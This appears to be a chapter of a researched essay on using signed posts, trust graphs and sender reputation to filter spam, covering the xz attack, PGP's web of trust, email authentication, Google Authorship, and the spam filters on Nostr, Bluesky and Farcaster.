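An attacker earned trust in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use, apparently with help from fake accounts. The programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024) traces the attack to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. Jia Tan contributed diligently and effectively for more than two years. According to sec.today's *Social engineering for open-source supply chain attack profit*, Jia Tan and two other identities, Dennis Ens and Jigar Kumar, pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, in summer 2022 to hand over the project. Ens and Kumar were apparently invented.

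Collin eventually gave Jia Tan the right to change the code, and then a maintainer's role. Jia Tan used this access to hide a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer, discovered it while looking into why his logins had become slightly slow, and the attack became public on 29 March 2024.

Better signatures wouldn't have stopped this. Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was "the person who was legitimately authorized to publish". A trust graph would also have given Jia Tan a good score, because the work was good and the maintainer's trust was real. Yu and colleagues had warned years earlier that fake accounts can behave well at first and attack later, and that the damage can far outweigh what they contributed in the meantime.

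Readers have less to fear from this than software projects do. One bad release of xz could have given attackers access to huge numbers of servers, while one bad post wastes a minute of Tom's time, and he can then unfollow the author. Writing two years of good bicycle posts to place one advertisement isn't worth the effort for a spammer, and Tom benefits from the good posts in the meantime. The tradeoff changes when the payoff is larger, as with a fake investment scheme or an election campaign, or when a model can write the posts for a few dollars.

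### Throwing away a bad name

A spammer whose key has a bad reputation can discard it and make another, which researchers call whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the effect of this on a community. Many players are repeatedly paired at random, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players can see the record attached to a partner's current name, but anyone can take a new name at any time.

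If newcomers are treated as well as members in good standing, a cheater loses nothing by returning under a new identity. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues", as Friedman and Resnick put it, by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record. If one spam run from a trusted account earns $50 and good standing is worth $5 a month, the dues must last at least ten months to make the run unprofitable. Honest newcomers go through the same ten months, because the community can't tell them from returning cheaters.

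Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can achieve much more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues. A kinder rule would be to trust every stranger until one of them cheats, and then trust none. That threat might keep everyone honest if nobody ever made a mistake, but Friedman and Resnick assume that people occasionally do, and one mistake would end the trust for everybody.

In a ranking that starts from Tom, new keys score zero, so a spammer who replaces a muted key with a new one gains little beyond escaping the mute. This tactic, called whitewashing, becomes useful wherever an app gives strangers a chance to be read, for instance by leaving replies open to everyone or reserving a few places in the feed for new authors. A more generous allowance for Ines in her first week also lets spammers gain more from each new key.

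Waiting periods alone are also a weak defence, because a spammer can create a thousand keys today and let them all age together with almost no effort. The requirements for gaining trust have to include something he can't do for a thousand keys at once.

### Making new accounts cost something

Proof of work, the puzzle that Douceur described, requires some computing time for each new key. If a puzzle needs about a million hashes, a phone that computes a million a second solves one puzzle per second, while a rented graphics card that computes five billion a second solves about 5,000. A puzzle hard enough to hold up the spammer would make honest people with old phones wait for hours. Puzzles meant for humans don't help much either. Alvisi and colleagues put the cost of beating a CAPTCHA, the test that asks people to read distorted text, at a fraction of a cent.

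Charging a fee for each key works better, because the spammer pays the same dollar as everyone else. If each key earns a tenth of a cent before people mute it, a one-dollar fee makes spamming unprofitable, but it won't stop someone who expects to take $500 from each victim. A dollar is also a lot to a person who lives on three dollars a day, and *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (2007) quotes Friedman and Resnick's worry that a fee may exclude the poor and people who are just looking around. Somebody also has to collect the money, and Yu and colleagues note that asking for payment or identity papers may scare off many users.

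Friedman and Resnick preferred to let people commit to a single name that they can't replace, so that newcomers who commit can be treated better. Some authority must make sure that nobody gets two of these names. Advocates of personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is one real person, have taken up that task.

A deposit is easier on honest newcomers than a fee, since they get it back. But somebody must decide when an account forfeits its deposit, and that person can be mistaken, corrupt or flooded with false complaints from fake accounts. *TrustDavis*, a design for online trade, avoids a central judge by having acquaintances insure one another. If Ravi knows Ines, he can guarantee her sales up to some amount, and a buyer who trusts Ravi is covered if she cheats. Honest traders can cap their losses to any group of colluding cheats, and changing names doesn't help a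 cheat, because nobody will insure the new name. Posts would be harder to insure than sales, because whether a parcel arrived is usually a matter of fact, while people might sincerely disagree about whether an article is junk.

An invite tree makes people answer for newcomers without using money. OpenSats describes pyramid, a Nostr relay by fiatjaf, where each member can invite a fixed number of others and is responsible for everyone who joins through them. Suppose Ravi mistakenly invites Viktor, who invites five fake accounts. Each of those invites five more, and each of the new accounts invites another five. Ravi's one mistake has let in 155 fakes, but the administrator can remove them all with one decision, by dropping Viktor's branch.

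It is hard to tell a bad branch from a popular one. Yu and colleagues, discussing similar records of who introduced whom in file-sharing networks, note that an honest user may also have brought in many people, directly or indirectly. Viktor could invite some real cyclists along with his fakes, so that dropping his branch would remove them too.

The administrator could punish Ravi as well, which would make him more careful but also give him a reason to invite only people he has known for years. Ines, whom he knows only from her posts, would then have to find someone more willing to take the risk. Open-source software projects that require vouching have begun to measure the burden this places on newcomers.

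## What happened when PGP, email and web search relied on author identity?

Before language models, three large systems were meant to assess messages or web pages partly by who wrote or sent them. From 1992, PGP users certified one another's keys. In the 2000s, mail providers began checking which domain had sent each message. From 2011 to 2014, Google invited writers to link their articles to a profile that appeared in search results. Of the three, only the email checks are in general use today.

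### PGP's web of trust

Privacy Enhanced Mail, an earlier system for secure email, traced every certificate back to a single top authority. PGP let any user certify another user's key. If Ravi met Ines and checked that a key was hers, he could sign it, and anyone who trusted Ravi could then rely on the key without meeting her. PGP users called the resulting network of signatures the web of trust.

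Each signature on a PGP key certified that the key belonged to the person named in it, according to *pgp_strong*, Netzschleuder's catalogue entry for data on the PGP web of trust. So a user could properly sign the key of someone whose posts they found worthless.

A user's copy of PGP kept two ratings for each key. One recorded how sure the user could be that the key belonged to the named person. The other, called trust, recorded how carefully the user thought the key's owner checked other people's keys. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz et al., 2011) describes the default rule in GnuPG, a free program compatible with PGP. GnuPG accepted a key if a chain of no more than five keys led to it and the user fully trusted every owner along the way, or if at least three separate chains led to it. Users set the trust ratings by hand, and the ratings stayed on their own computers,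 so fake keys could not gain acceptance by signing one another.

In December 2009 Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the whole database of the public key servers, where people published their keys and looked up other people's. It held 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 valid keys had ever signed another key or received a signature. The connected core, where a chain of signatures led from every key to every other, contained 44,952 keys, less than 2% of those uploaded. The core had grown from about 1,300 keys in the mid-1990s, and by December 2013 it had reached about 53,000, according to *Size of the PGP userbase?* (Pennock, 2013). The figure leaves out separate groups, such as companies whose staff sign only one another's keys.

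To join the core, a newcomer only had to get a signature from one member and sign one member's key. The German publisher Heise ran a service that signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the core. The other keys had Heise's signature, but no chain of signatures led from them back to the core. Signing someone's key mostly helps other people, so many users probably saw no reason to do it.

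Ulrich and colleagues judged PGP's web of trust effective among close contacts who signed often, and found that its clusters partly matched real social groups. That fits Brander's view that personal vouching suits a circle of about 150 people. The web was less reliable over longer chains of signatures. Even the best-placed key could reach only about 40,100 of the core's keys within five steps, and about a third of the core's members had signed fewer than three keys, which left few alternative chains.

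### Why ordinary users failed at PGP

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar asked twelve experienced email users to play the coordinator of a political campaign. Each had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted message. They used PGP 5.0, which had an attractive interface by the standards of the day. Four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to believe that the software had encrypted it for him. One participant forgot her passphrase and had to start again with a new key pair.

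Most of the trouble came from confusion about key pairs. To send a message that only Ravi can read, Ines has to encrypt it with Ravi's public key. Seven participants used their own public keys instead, so their colleagues couldn't read the messages. Another made a new key pair for each colleague. More than fifteen years later, researchers who tested a newer PGP tool still found it unusable for most people.

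These results are weaker evidence against signed posts than they first appear. Signing a post requires only the author's own key, and everyone in the test who managed to send an encrypted message also signed it. Ten of the twelve participants published their public keys. They did worse at judging other people's keys, which is what matters for a trust graph. Eight fetched their colleagues' keys from a server where anyone could have posted a key under any name. Only three wondered whether the keys were genuine, and none of the three used the ratings PGP provided for this.

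PGP could also raise a key's rating automatically once enough trusted keys had signed it, which Whitten and Tygar considered dangerous because users might not realise it was happening. Today's ranking apps go much further and do all the calculation themselves. This spares users a task they failed at, but they still have to notice when the result is wrong.

*Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) lists experts who abandoned PGP, including its creator, Phil Zimmermann, and Valsorda, who complained about the difficulty of maintaining keys over many years. S/MIME, a rival standard, did better in companies and governments, which had a strong reason to protect their messages and IT staff who could look after the keys.

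### The 2019 flooding of the key servers

PGP's key servers accepted any signature on any key, whether or not the key's owner approved, and never deleted anything. They also copied one another's contents, so a signature uploaded to one soon reached the others.

In the last week of June 2019, somebody used these rules to attack the keys of two well-known PGP developers, Daniel Kahn Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen. Gillmor writes in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that his key had received about 55,000 junk signatures, taking up 17 megabytes. Hansen's key received more than twice as much. An earlier attack on another developer's key had added only about 5,000 signatures.

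The damage came from the number of signatures. Nobody was tricked into trusting a false key, because GnuPG ignores signatures from people whom the user hasn't chosen to trust. But GnuPG could usually no longer import dkg's key from the servers, so people might not learn that he had replaced or cancelled it. On a computer that already had the flooded key, checking his signature on a piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one. In his advisory, Hansen warned that the attack was likely to break the software of anyone who imported a poisoned key.

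dkg recommended a new key server that does not distribute signatures from third parties at all. It also removes the name and email address from a key until the owner of that address agrees to publish them. This stops the flooding, but people can no longer use the server to find out who has vouched for whom.

A system that lets strangers attach signed statements to an author's key therefore also lets them attach so many that the key becomes unusable. Nostr's follow lists are safer because each list belongs to the follower. If a million spam keys follow Ines, her profile stays the same size. An app could still be overloaded if it downloaded every follow, report and label about her, so it has to choose whose statements to fetch before it calculates a score.

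### How mail servers check the sender's domain

Email originally had no way to check who sent a message. As Clark and colleagues explain, a message has two sender addresses, one on the envelope (the delivery instructions that mail servers exchange) and one in the From line that the reader sees. The original rules let a sender write anything in either.

Suppose Ines sends a newsletter from ines.example, and Viktor wants to send Tom a fake one. Three checks, added to email over about a decade, make this harder.

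1. **Sender Policy Framework (SPF).** Ines's domain publishes a list of the internet addresses allowed to send its mail. The list is in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domains. Tom's mail provider checks whether the sending computer is on the list for the domain on the envelope. Viktor can get past this by putting his own domain on the envelope and Ines's in the From line.
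2. **DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM).** Ines's mail server signs a hash of the message and chosen parts of its header with the domain's private key. It adds a line naming the domain, and Tom's provider fetches the matching public key from DNS. A changed message fails the check. But Viktor can sign his fake with the key for his own domain, and that signature is valid too.
3. **Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC).** The domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the From line. Viktor's fake now fails, because both of the earlier checks confirmed his domain and Tom sees Ines's. Ines also publishes an instruction on what to do with failures, and providers can send her reports of them.

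Forwarding can make legitimate email fail these checks. If Tom's old address forwards the newsletter to his new one, it arrives from a computer that isn't on Ines's list, so SPF fails. A mailing list that edits a message can break its DKIM signature, just as a blog theme can break the signature on a web page. In a newer system, Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), each forwarder signs a record of the checks it made. Tom's provider then has to decide whether to believe the forwarder.

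These checks authenticate domains, not people. A valid result for bob@gmail.com shows that the message came from a server authorised to send mail for Gmail. Google presumably asked Bob for a password, but Clark and colleagues note that Tom's provider can't verify that. It also can't tell whether someone called Bob owns the account. The domain's private key is on its mail server, so this is host custody, much like the default on Bluesky. The domain is a good stand-in for the author at ines.example, which has one user, but not at gmail.com, which has more than a billion.

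### Spammers signed up too

Wong, SPF's lead developer, advised mail providers and, tongue in cheek, spammers in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*. His tips for spammers included publishing SPF records, buying their own domains, reusing expired ones and trying to "fake out reputation services".

Many spammers authenticated their mail. Singaraju and Kang (2007), in *RepuScore*, estimated that about 35% of all email was authenticated and reported that spammers had been among the early adopters. A spammer who owned a domain could easily pass SPF, because the check confirmed only that the mail had come from that domain.

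Passing an authentication check was only weak evidence that a message sent to Gmail was legitimate. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, summarises a paper by Bradley Taylor, a Google engineer. Gmail could authenticate about 74% of legitimate mail and 40% of spam, partly by guessing which computers were likely to send mail for domains that hadn't published a list of them. If four in five incoming messages were spam, 320 spam and 148 legitimate messages out of every 1,000 would pass. A message that passed would still have a 68% chance of being spam, compared with 80% before the check.

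### Gmail's reputation score

Authentication became much more useful once Gmail combined it with a record of each domain's conduct. Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, describes a simple formula that sorted authenticated domains into spammy and not spammy. The score was the percentage of a domain's mail that was not spam:

reputation = 100 × (legitimate messages from the domain) / (all messages from the domain)

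The counts came from Gmail's automatic filters and from users who clicked "Report spam" or "Not spam". In the simplest version, each click corrects the filter's classification. Suppose a domain sends 10,000 messages and the filters pass 8,000 of them. Users report 700 of those as spam and mark 200 of the filtered messages as not spam. That leaves 8,000 − 700 + 200 = 7,500 legitimate messages, so the domain scores 75.

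According to Metro, mail from domains scoring below about 5 went to the spam folder, and mail from those scoring above about 80 went to the inbox. A filter that examined the message itself classified the rest, including mail from the domain in the example. Most domains scored near the top or bottom of the scale, so reputation alone decided a large share of cases. A user's own verdict on a sender apparently overrode the score for that user.

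This method needs no trust graph. Gmail already saw the mail of millions of people, so it could judge a domain by the mail it sent to all of them. Forged mail from Ines's domain would have damaged her score, but authentication made forgery much harder. In a white paper, the Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group (MAAWG), an industry body, described checking the sender's identity as the first step and judging the sender's reputation as the second.

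A smaller provider sees too little mail to do this well. Taylor hoped that a third party would offer a similar service to everyone, and Singaraju and Kang designed one. Each organisation would report the share of good mail it received from every domain, and a central authority would combine the reports. The new score is a weighted average, roughly

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × share of good mail in the latest period

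If α is 0.9, a domain with a score of 0.95 that suddenly sends only spam takes seven periods to fall below 0.5. If α is 0.5, it takes one period, but a single bad week also ruins an honest sender's score. To limit Sybil attacks, organisations with low scores couldn't vote. Singaraju and Kang tested the design on simulated mail and on 20 days of records from five cooperating domains, which is too little to show how well it would work against determined spammers.

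### What reputation couldn't settle

Spammers responded by sending from domains with good reputations. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report in *The War Against Spam* that spammers opened thousands of accounts on free mail services, whose outgoing mail passed SPF and DKIM. The services required each new user to solve a CAPTCHA, so spammers paid some people to solve them and tricked others into doing so to reach other content. Blocking gmail.com was not feasible, so Google had to police its own senders.

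Others hijacked accounts that already had friends. Hearn (2014), who worked on fighting abuse at Gmail, writes in *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* that Gmail relied heavily on the rule that friends don't spam you. The rule "broke completely" when criminals took over huge numbers of accounts and used them to write to the owners' contacts. Hearn thought it could work again with good enough account security. Tom's app faces the same problem when Viktor steals Ines's key.

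User reports had weaknesses too. Taylor and colleagues write that many people rarely or never used the buttons. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam reported it, a system that counted unreported mail as legitimate would learn to let that spam through. Hardly anyone checked the spam folder for legitimate messages, so mistakes there were harder to find. People also disagreed about what was spam. Google defined it as anything the user doesn't want, and only some users want a shop's weekly offers.

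Mail providers therefore kept checking the contents of messages. *Spam-resistance of different systems* (Perrin, 2014) reports Hearn's argument that email filters need features from a message's contents, such as its links, as well as from its sender. Each feature has its own reputation, which can spread to others. For example, according to the mail provider Fastmail, a domain starts to get a bad reputation when computers with bad reputations send email linking to it. Google still lists authentication as one signal among several, along with internet addresses, domains and user feedback.

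Content filters work better if spammers can't see how they work. Taylor and colleagues considered putting likely mistakes at the top of the spam folder to help users find them. They decided against it because spammers test messages on their own accounts and would have learned how close each one came to getting through. The formula for a ranking that starts from Tom is safer to publish, since knowing it doesn't get a spammer a follow from Ravi. An app that adds a content filter to its trust graph would have to keep the filter secret or accept that spammers will adapt to it.

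### Google's 2024 rules for bulk senders

Email authentication spread slowly while it was optional. By about 2013, 91.4% of legitimate mail sent to Gmail came from authenticated senders, according to a Google statement that Baxter copied to a web forum.

Since February 2024, Google has required everyone who sends mail to Gmail users to use SPF or DKIM, and anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to use both, as well as DMARC. Twilio, which sends email on behalf of businesses, warns its customers that Gmail rejects non-compliant mail. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe with one click and keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3%. They can track this rate and their reputation in Google's Postmaster Tools.

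Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. That figure doesn't measure the change in spam, because the same senders may have sent some of those messages with valid signatures instead. The 0.3% limit addresses spam more directly because it is based on recipients' complaints. Google uses authentication to make sure those complaints count against the right domain.

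### Agent Rank and Google Authorship

Google also considered signatures for web search. Its Agent Rank patent, filed in 2005 and granted in 2009, describes a search engine that collects signed content and gives each signer, or "agent", a reputation score. The signer could be a page's author, or a reviewer or editor who endorsed part of it. Links to signed content would raise the signer's score, as in PageRank, and a search engine could start from a seed group of trusted agents. New work by a signer with a high score would rank above unsigned work or work by less reputable signers. The patent suggests making scores hard to raise and easy to lower, to discourage people from signing poor content.

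Google's patent described a system close to what advocates of signed posts want today, but with one company calculating the scores. Google never announced that it had put the system into practice.

The programme that Google did launch, in June 2011, used no signatures. An author linked each article to a Google profile, using a label in the page's code to mark the author link, and the profile linked back to the site. A stranger couldn't claim the article, because adding the link required access to the site. Google showed the author's name, and for a time a photograph, beside the article in search results. Many people expected the programme to affect ranking eventually. In a 2013 book, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and Jared Cohen predicted that search engines would rank content tied to verified profiles higher, and that people who stayed anonymous might become irrelevant.

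Google removed the photographs in June 2014, saying it wanted a cleaner design that worked on phones, and ended the programme that August. John Mueller, who announced the decision, said the information was less useful to searchers than Google had hoped and could even distract them. Google's tests had found that removing it generally did not reduce traffic to sites and did not increase clicks on advertisements.

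Uptake was also poor. Stone Temple Consulting, a marketing firm, checked 500 authors at 150 major media sites and found that 70% had made no attempt to connect their articles to a profile. Others had set it up incorrectly. Google tried guessing authors from the text of pages, and once credited a recent *New York Times* article to Truman Capote, who had died in 1984.

The sample covered professional writers at large organisations, who had the most to gain from recognition. Typical bloggers may have done better, since they control their own sites, or worse, since they have no technical staff. The programme tested whether searchers wanted to see an author's name, not whether ranking by author would have improved the results.

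### Keys, scores and reasons to join

| System | Who held the keys | Who scored | Reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP's web of trust | Each user | Each user's own software | Private mail with other PGP users |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | The domain's mail servers | Each receiving mail provider | Mail that reaches the inbox |
| Agent Rank (patent only) | Each signer | The search engine | Higher ranking for good work |
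| Google Authorship | No keys, only a Google profile and access to the site | No public score | A name and photograph in search results |

Email senders had a strong incentive to authenticate their messages. A shop that ignored the 2024 rules could lose touch with its customers on Gmail, while a PGP user who signed nobody's key lost nothing. Email authentication also required far fewer people to act. One administrator can set up SPF and DKIM for thousands of colleagues, whereas every PGP user had to manage a key and assess other people's.

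The drawback was central control. A few large mail providers decide which mail arrives, using partly secret methods. Google Authorship depended even more on one company, since its profiles belonged to Google's social network, which Google closed to the public in 2019. Authors could not have taken a reputation built there elsewhere, whereas the owner of an email domain can change mail host and keep the name.

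Low uptake is also a problem for any system that ranks signed work above unsigned work. If 70% of good writers don't sign, the ranking pushes down most good writing. Gmail avoided this for nearly two decades by passing unauthenticated mail to its other filters, and it made authentication compulsory only after most legitimate senders had adopted it. A search engine for the open web would also have to accept unsigned pages until most good writers signed, and spammers could keep publishing them in the meantime. A social network can avoid this delay if its software signs every post from the start.

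## How well do social networks built on signed posts filter spam?

Nostr and Bluesky sign every post automatically, and so does Farcaster, a social network that registers its accounts on a blockchain. Spammers' software signs posts too, and all three networks have had a lot of spam.

### Nostr's spam waves and its filters

Nostr users recall three waves of spam. The first filled the global feed, which showed every public post, until people gave up on it. The second, in 2024, was junk replies under everybody's posts, and many users left for a while. The latest came from accounts that had already entered the trust graph. Batches of them answered posts with "GM", for "good morning", and all forwarded the same things. Nobody seems to have counted the spam posts.

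fiatjaf, in *The only solution to Nostr spam*, explains why replies are the hard case. Tom's main feed contains only people he follows, so spam rarely gets in, but anyone can reach his notifications by mentioning him. fiatjaf wants Tom's app to fetch mentions only from relays he has chosen, and Tom to choose relays that turn junk away. The inbox of the pyramid relay, for instance, accepts posts only from accounts within two follows of its members. A stranger who badly wants to reach Tom can go through a relay that charges a fee or demands proof of work.

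Spam is even harder to filter in other people's threads, because Tom's app fetches the replies from the author's relays. If Ines has picked a relay that lets spam through, Tom sees it under her posts. fiatjaf considers this her fault and expects visitors to tell her or stop visiting. Most people will never open their relay settings, so fiatjaf also asks app developers to choose good relays for users who don't care.

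An app on Tom's phone can also filter by trust graph, and OpenSats lists Amethyst, Damus and Coracle among the apps that do. But an app must download a post before it can filter it, and many relays return at most 500 replies at a time. A spammer who puts more than 500 replies under Ines's post can crowd out the real ones. Tom's filter would then discard all the spam and show him an empty thread. Five (2026), a Nostr user, proposes that relays stop the crude floods and apps then hide everyone outside the reader's graph unless the reader asks to see them.

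A relay that refuses spam protects only its own readers, because the same posts may be on dozens of other relays. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network*, Wei and Tyson (2024) found that 17.8 million posts from the second half of 2023 were each on an average of 34.6 relays. Of the 712 relays in the study, 87 charged a fee. Wei and Tyson estimate that donations could not cover the costs of 95% of the free ones, so much of the filtering would fall to people who already lose money by running a relay.

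Some relays also filter posts by their text. According to its developer, a new version of nspam, an openly released classifier for Nostr posts, raised accuracy from 92% to 97%. K.ai, replying to the announcement, expected spammers to look for posts it still misclassifies. The 97% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the test material was spam. If only 3% was, a filter that let everything through would also be 97% accurate.

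### One scoring service's figures

Maximum Sats, a small service that sells trust scores to app developers, makes the most specific claim about a Nostr trust filter. In February 2026 its operator reported a crawl of 51,551 accounts with 622,402 follows between them, about 12 each. The operator says a cut-off score of 10 out of 100 removes roughly 90% of spam and keeps nearly all legitimate accounts.

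The operator reports no test to support this estimate, and it doesn't fit the service's other figures. In a slightly smaller crawl that Maximum Sats describes, the top account scored 21, the hundredth scored 6, and most scored below 1. On that scale, a cut-off of 10 would leave fewer than a hundred accounts visible. The operator may have meant a different scale, since the service also publishes a composite score.

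The operator also reports that followers are spread almost equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.049, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one account has every follower. Two accounts picked at random would then differ by about one follower on average. Yet the same article describes a power law, in which a few accounts have far more followers than the rest, and lists one account with about 8,500. These descriptions can't both be right, so the 90% figure is best treated as a guess.

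The operator found that starting from different seeds considerably changed the order of the top 200 accounts. That matters for an app that recommends whom to follow. A spam filter depends only on which accounts fall below the cutoff, and changes in the top 200 are weak evidence about that.

The simplest trust filter hides every account that can't be reached through a chain of follows. Wei and Tyson counted 1.56 million keys that had posted at least once in six months, about 30 times as many as in the 2026 crawl. The counts come from different years and sets of relays, but the gap suggests that the follow graph leaves out most keys that have ever posted. Many of those were surely spammers' throwaway keys, but others must have belonged to people who tried Nostr and found no followers, and the filter hides both.

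There seems to be no independent test of any of these filters. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025), an academic survey, concludes that the effectiveness of such decentralised methods "remains uncertain", especially compared with moderation on central platforms.

### Bluesky's central moderation

Bluesky had 41.4 million users at the end of 2025, and the company does most of the spam filtering itself. Bluesky (2026) reports that users sent the company 9.97 million complaints that year, a quarter of them about spam. The company applied about 762,000 spam labels, 99% of them automatically, and the app hides posts with this label by default. During bulk attacks, its software also temporarily marked 370,000 accounts to give moderators time to review them. The company removed 2.08 million accounts for all reasons.

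Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, examined the public record of these labels from outside Bluesky. Half of the spam labels arrived within 1.7 seconds of the post, too fast for a reader to have reported it. Replies made up 99% of the spam-labelled posts, so spammers on Bluesky, like those on Nostr, post where strangers can reach a reader. But Singh and colleagues could retrieve only about 78,000 posts with the label, a tenth of the number of spam labels in Bluesky's report. Many of the rest had probably disappeared with the accounts that posted them, so the posts they retrieved may not be typical.

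In the audit, Singh and colleagues also tested the accuracy of Bluesky's labels, though not for spam. They agreed with 83.7% of a sample of labels for sexual, violent or abusive content. They then read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled only 6. So outsiders know how quickly Bluesky labels spam, but not how much it misses or how often it hides legitimate replies.

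Complaints per active Bluesky user halved between January and December 2025. Bluesky attributes part of the fall to extra staff who worked on bots and spam from May, and part to a backlog in January that had led people to report the same content repeatedly. The closest Bluesky figures to an estimate of how many accounts are run by AI models are about 63,000 complaints about bots and 3,619 accounts removed for suspected influence operations, a few of which may have used AI-generated media.

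Very little of this filtering depends on signatures. Bluesky automatically checks for patterns of behaviour and known signs of bot attacks, and a company with ordinary logins could run the same checks. The host signs posts for most users, so a signature adds little to the host's login check. Signatures are more useful on labels. Under AT Protocol's published rules, a labelling service signs each label, so an app that receives a label second-hand can check who issued it.

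Anyone can run a labelling service, and within two months of Bluesky opening the system in 2024, independent operators were issuing most of the labels. Some of these operators were tagging posts by topic rather than filtering anything. Users have to find and subscribe to independent services, whereas Bluesky's own labels apply to everyone from sign-up.

Bluesky's nearest equivalent to a vouch is its verification badge. The company chooses Trusted Verifiers, such as CNN and the European Commission, which can verify accounts in their own field. By the end of 2025 Bluesky and 21 of these organisations had verified 4,327 accounts, or about one user in 10,000. The badge helps readers spot impersonators but does not filter ordinary spam.

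The accounts a reader follows play a small part in filtering. Since October 2025 Bluesky has hidden replies that its software classifies as toxic, spammy or off-topic behind an extra click, unless they come from accounts the reader follows. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79% after the change. Readers probably saw less abuse, but people also don't report replies they never open. Bluesky gives no separate figure for spam.

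### Farcaster's fees, labels and scores

Farcaster accounts must pay to rent storage for their posts, partly to discourage spam, and the sign-up fee has ranged from $2 to $7. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Farcaster*, calculated that users had paid an average of about $3 each, including blockchain transaction costs. By March 2025 the network had 1.02 million accounts and 240 million posts. The fee covers a limited number of stored posts, and the network deletes the oldest ones when an account exceeds its quota. A spammer who doesn't need old posts to stay up can therefore keep sending new ones.

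The fee didn't keep spammers out. In January 2025 the company behind Warpcast, the main Farcaster app, published the spam labels it had given to users. pichi (2025), in *The Unwritten Rules of Warpcast*, summarised the file:

| Warpcast's label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be spammy | 242,780 | 50% |
| Might be spammy | 198,138 | 41% |
| Unlikely to be spammy | 43,778 | 9% |

pichi counts the first two groups together, which gives the much-repeated figure that 91% of Farcaster is spam. The middle label is closer to "not cleared", so half is a fairer reading, and even that depends on a model whose accuracy nobody has published. If the accounts in the worst group paid the average fee, they spent about $730,000 to join. Some of them presumably expected to earn it back, since Farcaster apps hand out cryptocurrency to active users.

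Warpcast defined spam as deliberately notifying people in a way that benefits the author and annoys the recipients. Its examples include generic replies written by a language model and following accounts in bulk. The team said that many bots are not spammy and many humans are. Its spam model uses an account's past activity, its links to other accounts, the text of its posts and other users' complaints, but the team kept the details secret so that spammers couldn't work around them.

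According to pichi, people who didn't follow a labelled user no longer saw that user's mentions, and few saw their replies. pichi believes this made matters worse, because an account whose replies go unanswered looks even more like a spammer. pichi also warned non-native English speakers against correcting their posts with ChatGPT, because readers would take them for bots. pichi told a reader that there were "MANY false positives" and that three people pichi had brought to Farcaster left over the labels. Another reader suggested buying an account with a clean label on a marketplace.

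Neynar (2025), a company that sells tools to Farcaster developers, gives every account a score from 0 to 1. Neynar also says that the score doesn't assess whether an account is human, and some AI agents score high while some people score low. The Base app, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, uses the score to filter notifications and replies. Neynar trains the scoring model on accounts it has already scored and checks the results against the same kinds of scores. It publishes no accuracy figure, and one calculated this way would measure how well the model reproduces Neynar's judgement, not whether readers agree with it.

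### Freenet's older filter

Freenet, a peer-to-peer network for anonymous publishing, is much older than the other three and went further in relying on a trust graph. Its users rate one another, and the software passes both endorsements and blocks along the links between them. If Tom trusts Ravi and Ravi blocks a spammer, Tom's software takes the block into account even if Tom has never encountered the spammer. Newcomers become visible to existing users by solving CAPTCHAs those users have set. Whether anyone else sees a newcomer's posts then depends on other people's ratings.

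A Freenet developer calculated that each reader's software would need to check about 15 to 30 other users a minute, on average, even if billions of people joined, because a person can pay attention to only so many others. On paper, this answers fiatjaf's worry about phones downloading gigabytes of spam. The calculation covers the filter's workload but doesn't estimate how much spam it would catch.

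### Newcomers and the people who score them

| Network | Role of the trust graph in filtering | A new account | Who computes the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nostr | Large for replies and notifications, though unmeasured | Hidden by many filters until somebody follows it | Readers' apps and a few services |
| Bluesky | Very small | Visible unless an automatic rule flags it | Bluesky, unless users add other services |
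| Farcaster | One input among several, with a secret weight | Pays to join and starts at 0.5 with Neynar | Mainly the Warpcast team and Neynar |
| Freenet | Nearly all of it | Solves CAPTCHAs, then depends on ratings | Each reader's software |

Bluesky is the easiest of these networks for a newcomer because it barely uses the trust graph. Its rules flag accounts that show signs of spamming, so an account with no history can pass. A Nostr filter requires signs that somebody knows the account, which a newcomer can't show. On Farcaster, which falls in between, Neynar recalculates scores hourly for accounts less than 30 days old and weekly for most others, because good newcomers may leave if apps shut them out.

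On Nostr, a new reader who follows nobody has an empty trust graph, so a strict filter hides the entire network. Five proposes a "bootstrapper" account that would help people get started and that they could later switch off.

Account scoring on Farcaster is more concentrated than post delivery. Farcaster had about 3,000 servers, though Ye and colleagues found that the busiest fifth received 91% of the posts apps submitted, probably because popular apps use them by default. But two scorers, the Warpcast team and Neynar, largely determined who saw those posts. pichi estimated that 95% of users relied on Warpcast, and developers of other tools had begun to use Warpcast's spam labels to limit access, according to *Warpcast Spam Labels and Starfish*.

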